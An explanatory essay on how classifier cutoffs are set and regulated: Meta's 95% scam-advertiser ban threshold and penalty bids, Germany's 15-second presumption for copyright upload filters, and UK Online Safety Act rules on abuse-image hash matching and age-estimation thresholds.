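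Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported both figures on November 6, 2025, in the first article of a series that won a Pulitzer Prize. The series draws on documents that Meta's finance, legal, engineering and safety staff wrote over four years. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" of how the company deals with fraud.

### A score before each auction

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram compete in an automated auction for each chance to show someone an ad. Before the bidding, Meta's systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser if the estimate is at least 95%. If the estimate is lower but still points to a likely scammer, Meta lets the advertiser bid but charges it more to win. Meta introduced these "penalty bids" in 2024. Reuters did not report the score at which the penalty begins.

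The highest bid does not always win, because Meta also gives each ad a value for quality. In an example from Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), a $2 bid with a quality value of $2 beats a $3 bid with a quality value of $0.50. A penalty makes it harder for an ad to win. If Meta took $2 off a suspect's bid, the suspect would have to bid more than $6 to beat an honest rival's $4.

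Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Critics say Meta profits from the policy. Both claims can be true because Stone and the critics are comparing the policy with different alternatives. In an invented example, a suspected scammer buys 1,000 ad slots at $5 each, and other advertisers would pay $4 for any slot the suspect loses. The penalty raises the suspect's price to $5.50 per slot.

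| | Suspect's ads shown | Meta's revenue from the 1,000 slots |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| Penalty bid | 600 | $4,900 |
| Ban | 0 | $4,000 |

The penalty removes 400 ads and costs Meta $100 compared with doing nothing, but it leaves 600 ads running that a ban would remove, and Meta earns $900 from them. The penalty may also drive out the less harmful suspects, since a scam that takes more from each victim can afford higher ad prices.

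### What 95% implies

Under the expected-cost rule, a 95% cutoff implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster (0.95 ÷ 0.05). The normal 80% cutoff for hiding Instagram comments implied a ratio of only four. If the scores are calibrated, 94 of every 100 advertisers scoring 94% are fraudsters, and Meta lets them keep advertising to avoid banning the six honest businesses.

Such a high ratio has some justification, because a ban could close a small shop that finds most of its customers on Instagram, while a banned fraudster can often return under a new name. Checking advertisers' identities would make each ban more effective and so justify a lower cutoff. Meta estimated that checking every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue, and decided to do it only where the law required. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and that verified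 advertisers already supplied 70% of revenue.

But fraudsters who escape a ban can do enormous harm. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month in advertising revenue, and the fraudsters presumably expected to take more than that from their victims.

The 19-to-1 figure also depends on three assumptions: that the scores are calibrated, that the alternative to a ban is doing nothing, and that a correct ban costs Meta nothing. Outsiders can't check whether the scores are calibrated. If only 80% of advertisers scoring 95% were fraudsters, the ratio would be 4 to 1.

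The second assumption is false, because Meta charges likely scammers more when it does not ban them. Suppose the higher price prevents 40% of the harm a fraudster would do. A ban then prevents only the other 60%, so the cutoff implies that a wrongful ban is about 11 times (19 × 0.6) as bad as letting a fraudster advertise at the normal price. This ignores any harm the higher price does to honest advertisers.

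The third assumption matters most here. Write R for the revenue Meta loses by banning an advertiser, guilty or innocent, and let C_FP and C_FN cover only the other costs of a wrongful ban and a missed fraudster. Setting penalty bids aside, a ban is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP + R < p × C_FN

which gives

p > (C_FP + R) / (C_FP + C_FN).

| Cost of a wrongful ban | Cost of a missed fraudster | Revenue lost by any ban | Cutoff |
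|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 95% |

If Meta considered only errors, a 95% threshold would imply that it saw banning an honest advertiser as 19 times as bad as failing to ban a fraudulent one. It could also have reached 95% while seeing the two errors as equally bad, if it gave enough weight to the revenue lost by banning an advertiser. The threshold alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but Meta's other rules offer some evidence.

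### Strikes and protected accounts

Meta also counts strikes against advertisers. According to a 2024 document, it blocked small advertisers only after flagging them for financial fraud at least eight times. Some big spenders, known as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Santa Clara County cites another 2024 document, reviewed by the Wall Street Journal, that put the limit at eight to 32 automated strikes, or four to 16 when employees escalated the problem.

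Eight strikes is a demanding test, because if each flag had an even chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all eight would be wrong only one time in 256. In practice one faulty rule may flag many similar ads, so the errors are not independent. An innocent reason to allow large advertisers more strikes is that they collect more mistaken ones. At an error rate of 0.5%, a company that runs 100,000 ads would collect 500. Counting strikes as a share of ads would correct for this, but big spenders can have a high share too. Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. It charged the company more and kept its business, a choice that doubt about whether the ads were deceptive can hardly explain. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company.

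Meta also let ads bought through its main Chinese advertising agencies keep running after its systems flagged them, until a human reviewed them. That review could take days or never happen. Meta often removed other advertisers' flagged ads immediately.

Some scams escape any threshold because Meta's written policy does not cover them. Singapore's police sent the company 146 examples, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its rules. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as large technology companies.

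### The limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. The limit covered revenue from both scam ads and harmless ads blocked by mistake, so R counted as a cost even when a ban was correct. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

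If staff did treat the $135 million as a limit on lost revenue, it could determine the cutoff. They would ban the highest-scoring advertisers first and stop when the losses reached that amount. If fraud then doubled, they would reach the limit sooner and have to require more certainty before each ban, even though users would be in greater danger. Reuters did not report how Meta arrived at 95%, so the two numbers may be unrelated.

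Meta estimated in December 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year. The $135 million limit is less than 4% of six months' revenue from those ads. Meta had also projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected one.

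Other targets support Stone's claim that 0.15% did not cap all enforcement. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from prohibited ads from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The first reduction alone is far larger than 0.15% of revenue. But, as Santa Clara County objects, a growing company can meet such a target without removing many ads. Meta's revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to about $201 billion in 2025. If prohibited ads had made up 7.3% of 2025 revenue, income from them would have fallen by only 12%, although their share of revenue would have fallen by 28%.

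Meta's experience in China suggests that detection was not the main obstacle. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut prohibited ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then asked the team to pause after what a document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". It later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

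### Fines as a cost

Meta expected to pay up to $1 billion in penalties over scam ads. According to a November 2024 document, the riskiest scam ads earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than the likely cost of a settlement. Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation, according to the same document. The month before, executives had presented Zuckerberg with a plan that focused on countries where they feared regulation soon. Stone denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced.

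One large fine barely changes the calculation for a single ad. Spread over a year of 15 billion ads a day, a $1 billion fine comes to about 0.02 cents per ad shown, while each brings in about 0.13 cents of revenue. Taiwan instead threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit there, and Meta rushed to verify its advertisers. Taiwan's digital ministry credits stricter rules with a 96% fall in scam investment ads, though it also took other measures, including its own AI system for scanning ads. Meta showed the ads blocked in Taiwan more often in other countries.

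Meta may also have underestimated how much it could lose in American courts. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed its platforms to addict children. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in a privacy case. Neither case concerned scam ads, but both sums are far above $1 billion.

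### What the complaints attack

Several governments and consumer groups have sued over the ads, relying heavily on the Reuters articles. The US Virgin Islands sued first. The Department of Licensing and Consumer Affairs' *Complaint* (2025) contrasts Meta's assurances of safety with the risk of fraud. Most later claims also concern what Meta told the public and barely address the 95% threshold.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Class Action Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), filed in April on behalf of Facebook users in Washington, D.C., accuses Meta mainly of misleading statements and omissions. The group wants damages and an order that Meta stop misleading residents about the risks. Meta could largely comply with such an order by publishing its 95% cutoff and continuing to use it.

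The complaint also wrongly says that Meta charges advertisers more, instead of removing their ads, even when the odds of fraud are as high as 95%. Meta starts banning advertisers at 95%. The complaint then mistakenly compares the 134 million scam ads Meta removed in 2025 with the 15 billion shown each day. The daily figure counts an ad every time it is shown, while the removal figure counts it only once.

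Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta on May 11, 2026, under state laws on false advertising and unfair competition. Its complaint came closer to challenging the threshold, alleging "on information and belief", meaning without direct proof so far, that Meta can raise the 95% figure to smooth its earnings or hit revenue targets. It does not allege that Meta has done so. The county's list of design defects includes the surcharge and the weighing of lost revenue, but it omits the 95% cutoff and proposes no other number.

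The county argues that Meta "need only reject" ads it considers likely scams, but this treats a likely scam as a known one. If Meta rejected every advertiser with a calibrated score above 50%, it would reject 40 honest advertisers for every 100 that scored 60%. If a court prohibited only the surcharge, Meta could comply by letting suspected advertisers bid at the ordinary price, which would probably increase the number of scam ads.

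The threshold may still matter to the false-advertising claim. Meta's website says it removes prohibited content "as soon as we become aware of it". To rule on whether that statement is false, a court may have to decide whether Meta is "aware" of a fraud when its system estimates a 90% probability of it. The county treats such reassurances as part of the misconduct (Insurance Journal, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), Meta replied that the suit relies on reporting that "distorts our motives", and that the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025.

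On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads. The suit alleges deceptive trade practices and accuses Meta of helping fraudsters design and target their ads, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. Horwitz and Paul report that the state wants penalties, restitution, Meta's profits from the ads and an order requiring the company to address scam ads instead of profiting from them. To enforce that order, a judge would need a way to determine how much fraud Meta is allowed to miss. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said the attorney general had refused to discuss its work against scams.

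### Section 230 and Meta's other defences

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of material that other people provide. Deciding which ads to remove resembles a publisher's work, so Meta would have a strong defence against a direct legal challenge to its cutoff. This is probably one reason plaintiffs focus on Meta's own conduct, such as making public promises, charging advertisers it suspects of fraud more and offering AI tools that write ad copy. When Horwitz placed test ads hinting at a 10% weekly return, Meta's software suggested adding a promise of "steady weekly income".

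Such arguments do not always get around Section 230. In September 2026 a federal judge held that Section 230 barred a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe, although the plaintiffs may amend their claims (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). Meta has raised the same defence against the Consumer Federation, which replied that the "sweeping immunity" Meta wants "is not the law" (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)).

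Meta also invokes Section 230 against a lawsuit by financial advisers whose faces appeared in fake investment ads (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). In August a judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling" in what appears to be the same case (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*). In July a judge dismissed suits by two groups of investors who had lost nearly $30 million, on a different ground, that federal securities law bars such claims under state law. That dismissal may not be final (Law360, *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*).

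Other Facebook users who lost money to fake ads have taken their case to a federal appeals court. Meta told the court in September that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of preventing all exposure to misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). No cutoff could prevent all exposure, so the argument is reasonable for scams Meta did not detect, but it is weaker for advertisers Meta had already identified as likely scammers and charged extra.

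## Germany's copyright law and its numeric limits for upload filters

Germany's parliament wrote its numeric limits for copyright filters into a statute, whereas Meta chose its 95% threshold privately and the public learned of it from a news report. Under the German law, if a user's video uses at most 15 seconds of a film and meets a few other conditions, the platform must presume that this is lawful and generally has to keep the video online until someone successfully complains.

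### Best efforts and lawful uploads

The German law implements Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which covers services such as YouTube that make money from large collections of user uploads. Article 17 makes a platform liable for infringing uploads unless it has tried to get a licence, removes works promptly when notified, and makes "best efforts" to keep out specific works that rightholders, such as authors and film studios, have identified. Article 17 also requires that these measures not make lawful uploads unavailable. Users must be able to rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche (roughly, imitating or remixing existing work).

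Platforms use matching programs to find the identified works. Such a program reduces a rightholder's reference file to a fingerprint, a compact description of its sound or images, and compares each new upload with it. A match can show that an upload contains 12 seconds of a particular film, but whether those 12 seconds are a quotation depends on how the uploader uses them. A critic who shows a car chase to explain its editing is quoting the film. Someone who puts the same chase into a collection of favourite scenes probably isn't, although the clip's fingerprint is the same. A language model that was also given the critic's commentary could estimate the probability that the clip is a quotation, but someone would have to choose a cutoff for that score too.

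### Poland's challenge

In May 2019 Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the filtering duty. It argued that platforms could comply only by checking uploads automatically before publication, that filters would block lawful material, and that a delayed upload might no longer interest anyone.

In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022, case C-401/19), the Court of Justice of the EU accepted much of this. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to automatic filtering. The Court therefore held that Article 17 restricts freedom of expression and that the EU legislature is responsible for the restriction.

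The Court of Justice still upheld Article 17 because of its safeguards, which the Court read strictly. SCL's *Court of Justice dismisses Polish Government’s action against Article 17* summarises the main requirement, that a filter must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. The Court also held that platforms cannot be required to block an upload if they would have to assess its content independently to find it unlawful.

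The Court gave no figure for "adequately". It evidently expected some mistakes, since one of the safeguards lets people complain when platforms block their lawful uploads. The Court also examined only the directive and left national laws for later cases. Germany's numeric limits had applied for almost nine months by then, and the judgment neither approved nor rejected them.

### What the German act presumes

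Germany's parliament passed the *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021) in May 2021, and its rules for platforms took effect on August 1, according to the German government. The bill submitted to the Bundestag gave the reason for the presumption, which was to avoid disproportionate blocking by automated systems. A platform that uses such a system must presume that an upload is lawful if it meets three conditions:

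1. It contains less than half of the other person's work.
2. It combines the borrowed part with other content.
3. The borrowed part is within the limits for minor uses, or the uploader has flagged the use as legally permitted.

The limits for minor uses are:

| Borrowed material | Limit |
|---|---|
| Film or other moving images | 15 seconds |
| Soundtrack | 15 seconds |
| Text | 160 characters |
| Photograph or graphic | 125 kilobytes |

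The limits apply only if the use is non-commercial or brings in insignificant income. Each limit applies per work, so a video essay could use 15 seconds from each of ten films. The "half" in the first condition means half of the borrowed work, however long the upload is. Pictures are exempt from that condition, so users may show them whole.

Specht-Riemenschneider, a Bonn law professor who gave the Bundestag an expert opinion on the bill, pointed out that these limits create only a temporary presumption that a use is legal, which a complaint can overturn. A ten-second clip can still infringe copyright, and the limit determines whether it stays online during a dispute. An earlier ministry draft would have permitted minor non-commercial uses outright, with the platform paying for them.

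Both a program and a user can check all four limits without judgment, whereas a user can't look up a classifier's score. The limit for pictures is the oddest because file size measures quality more than quantity. The same photograph might take up three megabytes on a camera and 100 kilobytes after compression. The limit is also hard to apply to a photograph shown in a video, because the photograph has no file size of its own there.

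### Twelve seconds of a film

Suppose a student posts a 40-second commentary that includes a 12-second clip from a 100-minute film. The student earns nothing from it, and the studio has asked the platform to block the film. The platform's filter detects the clip before publication. The clip is 0.2% of the film, the student has combined it with 28 seconds of other material, and its picture and sound each last less than 15 seconds. The platform must therefore publish the commentary, and the student does not have to claim that the clip is a quotation.

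The platform must immediately tell the studio that the video is online and that it can complain. A complaint must give reasons, and the platform must let the student respond. An impartial person then decides within a week of the complaint, and the video stays up until then. The clip's length no longer decides the outcome, because the reviewer must determine whether the clip is a quotation or falls under another exception. Whoever loses can go to court.

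If the studio is a "trustworthy" rightholder and a person there has checked the video, it can declare that the presumption is wrong and that leaving the video up would significantly harm the film's commercial exploitation. The platform must then block the video immediately, until it has decided the complaint. Poland complained about this kind of delay, which could make a commentary on a film in its opening week miss most of its audience. The act does not define "trustworthy", but a rightholder who repeatedly makes false declarations temporarily loses access to the procedure.

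Small changes to the example lead to different results.

| Borrowed material | Result at upload |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds of the film, with commentary | Published automatically |
| 20 seconds of the film, with commentary | Published if the student flags it as permitted |
| 12 seconds of the film, with nothing added | No presumption, so the filter may block it |
| 12 seconds of a 20-second advertisement, with commentary | No presumption, because 12 seconds is more than half |
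| 12 seconds of a live football match, with commentary | No presumption until the broadcast ends, if the rightholder has asked for this |

In the second case, the platform has to tell the student about the studio's request, explain that the use needs a legal basis, and let the student flag it. If the video is already online when the request arrives, the student has 48 hours to flag it before the platform automatically blocks it. Flagging is riskier than staying under the limit because the act shields users from copyright liability during the complaint procedure only for minor uses, and users who repeatedly flag uploads wrongly lose the option for a time.

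The act also reduces the platform's incentive to overblock. The platform isn't liable for a use presumed lawful while a complaint is pending, provided it decides the complaint on time. After the decision, it owes damages only if it mishandled the complaint. If it repeatedly blocks lawful uploads, a users' association can sue to make it stop.

### Length and match confidence

The fifteen-second limit concerns how much of a work an upload uses. Before a platform can apply it, its matching program has to detect the work in the upload, which depends on how closely the fingerprints of the two must match. The act sets no cutoff for this match, so the platform chooses one, subject to the general requirements of high industry standards and proportionality. Rightholders can ask for "appropriate" information about how the blocking works, but the act does not expressly entitle them or users to know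 the cutoff.

A loose cutoff catches more altered copies, such as a mirrored or sped-up film, but it also produces more false matches. The 15-second limit does little for people affected by false matches. If a pianist uploads her own three-minute recording of a Bach piece and the program wrongly matches it to a record label's version, it will report three minutes of borrowed music and probably the label's whole recording. The upload then fails the test for the presumption, although she has borrowed nothing from the label. The act forbids blocking her recording, but she may have to complain to get it back.

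The legal limit is exact, but the cutoff also affects the length that the program measures. If a user talks over part of a 17-second clip, the program might recognise only 14 seconds and treat the clip as a minor use. With a looser cutoff, it might recognise all 17 seconds and ask the user to flag the clip.

### YouTube's Content ID

YouTube's matching system, Content ID, lets rightholders choose in advance whether to block a matching video, leave it up and take its advertising income, or only track its audience. In 2025 the system made about 2.5 billion claims, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Only 4,454 rightholders actively used it, but they accounted for over 99% of copyright actions on YouTube. They chose to take the advertising income in more than 90% of claims. The German presumption would not help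 the uploaders much in those cases, because it protects a video against blocking and does not mention the uploader's advertising income.

Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67% of those disputes. Those who appealed after a rightholder rejected their dispute won 75% of the time. The share of all claims that were wrong would be about 0.35% if every undisputed claim was right, and 67% if undisputed claims were wrong as often as disputed ones. The true share is presumably much closer to 0.35%, since people with a good case are more likely to object, but many of them may not bother when the video stays up and would have earned them very little.

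Even the disputes that uploaders win are hard to interpret. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* explains that a dispute counts as resolved in the uploader's favour if the claimant drops the claim or fails to answer in time. A rightholder may let a valid claim lapse because the video isn't worth the effort. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* also says that the claimant reviews the dispute first and has 30 days to do so, whereas the German act requires an impartial decision within a week.

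Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune*, tested Content ID by uploading several thousand videos in private mode. The system flagged about 45% of the uploads it should have left alone and missed about 45% of those it should have flagged. These rates describe the test uploads and don't mean that 45% of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims are false. The researchers considered the matching technology advanced. They attributed the wrongful flags to "copyright trolls", who make improper claims, and the imbalances in enforcement mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use the system. A stricter match cutoff would not fix either problem, because a program can identify a recording correctly and still send the money to someone who has no right to it.

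YouTube also has a time limit, but unlike the German one, it applies to the length of the whole upload. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, the platform blocks any Short (a vertical video of up to three minutes) that is longer than one minute and has an active claim, whatever the rightholder prefers. Under this rule, 12 seconds of a song could get a 70-second Short blocked but not a 50-second one.

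The published totals are not broken down by country, so they can't show how often the German presumption has kept a lawful video online. The act gives researchers a right to data on how platforms detect and block content, unless the platform has an overriding interest in secrecy. The platform can charge researchers for its costs. The data could show how many uploads fall just under 15 seconds and how often reviewers later find them unlawful.

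### Objections to fixed limits

Commenting on the earlier ministry draft, the music industry association BVMI (2020) objected that a short clip can be the valuable part of a song, and pointed out that TikTok had built its business on seven-second music clips. It feared that platforms would no longer need individual licences and that someone could write software to reassemble whole songs and films from permitted fragments.

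The final act deals fairly well with reassembly, since a fragment with nothing added is not presumed to be permitted. The objection about value is stronger, because the 15-second limit is twice the length of those TikTok clips and a chorus can fit within it. Platforms must pay authors appropriate remuneration through collecting societies for uses presumed to be permitted, but a rightholder who would rather refuse permission has to complain about each video.

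The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2021), a German civil liberties group, objected that the limits protect too few uploads. It argued that because an upload has to meet several conditions at once, platforms with automated filters would have to block some lawful uses, contrary to Article 17. For example, a parody of the 20-second advertisement in the table may need to use more than half of it to be recognisable, and flagging the parody would not create the presumption. A critic who quotes a 60-character haiku in full has the same problem, because the quotation is well within the 160-character limit but uses the entire work.

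The Court's judgment a year later strengthened this objection, since a filter that applies the "half" condition mechanically does not distinguish a parody from a copy. Germany can reply that the act separately forbids blocking lawful uploads and gives users a quick complaint procedure. The Court did not say how many lawful uploads a filter may block before it stops distinguishing "adequately", so it is unclear whether these safeguards are enough.

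Both sides' examples arise because the act uses length as a stand-in for lawfulness. Raising the limit to 30 seconds would protect more quotations but also more copied choruses, and lowering it to five seconds would protect fewer of both. The act softens this effect by letting users flag longer clips, so a 16-second quotation needs one extra step instead of being blocked.

### The EU's copyright review in 2026

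The directive called for a review no earlier than June 2026. In September the European Commission opened a consultation on possible copyright reforms and ran it until November 3. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) lists the consultation's four subjects as the use of protected works in AI, piracy of live events and other time-sensitive content, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research. Article 17's filtering duty is not among them, although tougher rules on live piracy could affect how quickly platforms have to block a broadcast. In November, Germany and ten other member states called for new copyright rules for AI, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026).

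## Abuse-image matching and age checks under the UK Online Safety Act

Unlike the German statute with its 15-second limit, the UK's Online Safety Act sets no numerical limit for the classifiers it relies on. The act requires social media, file-sharing and search companies to reduce the risk of illegal and harmful content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Ofcom's codes of practice describe measures that count as compliance, but they use standards such as "highly effective" and leave each company to set the cutoff. A company that breaches its duties can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

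### "Reasonable grounds to infer"

Under section 192 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (Part 11, *Supplementary and general*), a company must treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that the post is illegal. This means the company has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of a criminal offence is present, including the offender's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed.

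A teenager who messages a brother, "I'll kill you if you tell Mum", is probably joking, but a program that checks one message at a time may not be able to distinguish the joke from a real threat.

The test is hard to express as a probability. If an offence has three elements and a model assigns each an 80% probability, independently of the others, the chance that all three are present is only 51%. The act requires reasonable grounds for all the elements together, but doesn't specify whether 51% is enough.

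Companies can also reach different answers about the same post, because each judges by the information reasonably available to it. That depends on the company's size and capacity and on whether people, machines or both make the judgment. For example, a large platform that can check a sender's earlier messages might have to leave up a post that a hobby forum would have to remove.

OSA Network's *Illegal content judgements guidance* reports that in July 2023 members of the House of Lords from several parties worried that the test would lead companies to remove too much. Their concern had some basis, because evidence for a defence often lies outside the post, and when a company has no such evidence, the second part of the test favours removal. Ofcom's *Volume 5 illegal harms consultation* points out that companies may also remove legal posts if their terms of service make this clear. They therefore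 risk little by removing too much.

Images of child sexual abuse avoid most of these difficulties. The law firm Bird & Bird's guide, *The Online Safety Act*, gives them as an example of content whose mere existence involves an offence, regardless of the poster's state of mind. If experts have already identified an image as abuse, the remaining task is to recognise uploaded copies of it.

### Recognising a copy

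An ordinary file hash, a short code computed from a file, cannot recognise altered copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. A perceptual hash, like the fingerprints that copyright filters use, describes what the picture looks like. One simple method shrinks the image to a small grey grid and compares 64 pairs of side-by-side squares, writing 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 otherwise. Resizing the picture might change two or three of the 64 bits, while two unrelated pictures differ in about half.

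The program compares each upload's hash with a list of hashes of known images and counts the bits that differ. This count is called the distance, and the company must choose the largest distance it will treat as a match. In an explanation reposted by WiredGov, Ofcom refers to finding "the same or similar versions" of an image, and the company's cutoff determines how similar they must be.

The table shows what would happen with a list of one million hashes if unrelated pictures had completely random 64-bit hashes.

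| Largest distance that counts as a match | Chance that an innocent upload matches | False matches in 10 million uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1 in 2.2 million | 4 or 5 |
| 8 bits | 1 in 3,600 | about 2,800 |
| 10 bits | 1 in 100 | about 99,000 |

If those uploads included 100 real copies and the program found them all, about 96% of its matches would be right at a distance of 5, but only about 3% at a distance of 8. As with copyright filters, the stricter setting would miss more altered copies. The length of the list matters too. Doubling it roughly doubles the false matches, so a company can change its error rate just by downloading an update. (Real systems use other hashes, and real photographs aren't random, since many have a bright sky above dark ground. The table therefore does not describe any particular product.)

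### An "appropriate balance"

Perceptual hash matching should use a distance that strikes "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", according to Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services*, which cover intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's existing measure for child abuse images takes the same approach. Ofcom expects a company to weigh how common the material is likely to be on its service, what share of its matches are false, and how well its other checks catch those mistakes. The company must keep a written record of the measures it takes and review the balance regularly.

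Precision depends on the base rate, which is a good reason not to prescribe one threshold for every service. Suppose a program finds 90% of known abuse images and wrongly matches one innocent image in a thousand. On a file-sharing site where one upload in a hundred is a known abuse image, 90% of its matches are correct. On a family photo service where one upload in a million is, fewer than one match in a thousand is correct, so that company needs a much stricter threshold or many reviewers.

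But the same wording makes a poor cutoff hard to challenge. A company could choose one that misses half of the altered copies, record that its reviewers were overloaded, and call the balance appropriate. Ofcom would then have to show that the company's reasoning was bad, whereas with a fixed minimum it would only have to show that the company fell below it.

The standard for human review is similarly open-ended. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) is meant to help companies decide how much matched content people should review.

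Ofcom uses exact numbers elsewhere. The *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* apply the intimate-image measure to high-risk services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users, among others. A company can count its users fairly easily, but it can't count the abuse images its system missed and would need a test collection of such images to estimate their number.

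### Apple's 30 matches

In August 2021 Apple published figures of a kind that Ofcom leaves companies to set. It planned to check photos against a list of known abuse images when people uploaded the photos to iCloud, its online storage service, with part of the check running on the user's phone. Apple's hashing program, NeuralHash, was designed to give an altered copy of an image the same hash as the original, whereas PhotoDNA, an older program, gives it a similar one (Caudill, 2021). Apple therefore didn't need a distance cutoff for comparing hashes and instead set a threshold for the number of matches in an account.

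In a review of the system's security, Apple (2021) expected to start with a threshold of 30 matching pictures. Below that number, encryption would prevent Apple from seeing or counting the matches. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's reviewers would look at low-resolution versions of the matches. If they confirmed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to a child safety organisation.

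Apple set its threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. In a test on 100 million innocent photographs, NeuralHash had produced three false matches. Apple's calculation assumed a false-match rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate in the test, and a photo library larger than any that existed.

At that assumed rate, an innocent person with 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of at least one false match, so a threshold of one would flag about 10,000 of every million such people. With a threshold of 30, the chance of being flagged stays below one in a trillion even for a library of five million photographs, if false matches are independent. Independence is doubtful because people often take several nearly identical pictures in a row, and if one is falsely matched, the others may be too. Apple's wide margin allows for some of this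 clustering, and human review would catch many of the remaining mistakes.

The threshold would have caused many false negatives. Apple would never have detected somebody with 20 known abuse images, because that number was under the threshold. Apple could have lowered the threshold after more testing, but it promised never to go below what the one-in-a-trillion limit required.

Customers, privacy advocates and some of Apple's own employees objected to the plan, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*. Many critics worried less about accidental matches than about deliberate misuse, such as a government forcing Apple to search for political images. Error rates measured on innocent photographs don't measure that risk. Apple answered that it would use only hashes supplied independently by child safety organisations under at least two different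 governments, ship the same list to every user and let outsiders audit it. These safeguards would have made secret additions harder, but they depended on Apple keeping to the design if a government told it to change it.

Attackers might also alter innocent pictures so that they matched. As a defence, Apple planned to run a second, independent hash on its servers before any human review. Educated Guesswork examines this defence. Apple shelved the plan in 2022. It had published its threshold and explained how it chose the number, but this did little to settle whether a phone should check its owner's photographs at all.

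### Why a check for 18 may use 25

The act also requires services that carry pornography to keep children out with age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is under 18. Ofcom's guidance of January 2025 gives four criteria:

- Technical accuracy means that the method determines age correctly under test conditions.
- Robustness means that it also works in real conditions and resists simple tricks.
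- Reliability means that its results are reproducible and come from trustworthy evidence.
- Fairness means that it avoids bias and discriminatory results.

Checking a face against photo identification can qualify, as can facial age estimation, but ticking a box to say "I am over 18" does not. None of the four criteria has a minimum score.

A facial age estimator predicts a person's age from a photograph. Its predictions are often wrong by several years, so a site that admits everyone with an estimate of 18 or more will admit many children. A site can admit fewer children by requiring a higher estimated age and asking everyone below it for other proof. British shops do much the same under "Challenge 25", asking anyone who looks younger than 25 for identification before selling them alcohol.

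Suppose age estimates are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. A 16-year-old would then be estimated as 18 or older about a quarter of the time, since that takes an overestimate of two years or more. An estimate of 25 or older would take an overestimate of at least nine years, or three standard deviations.

| Required estimate | 16-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who need other proof | 30-year-olds who need other proof |
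|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25% | 37% | 25% | under 0.01% |
| 21 | 5% | 9% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 23 | 1% | 2% | 84% | 1% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 95% | 5% |

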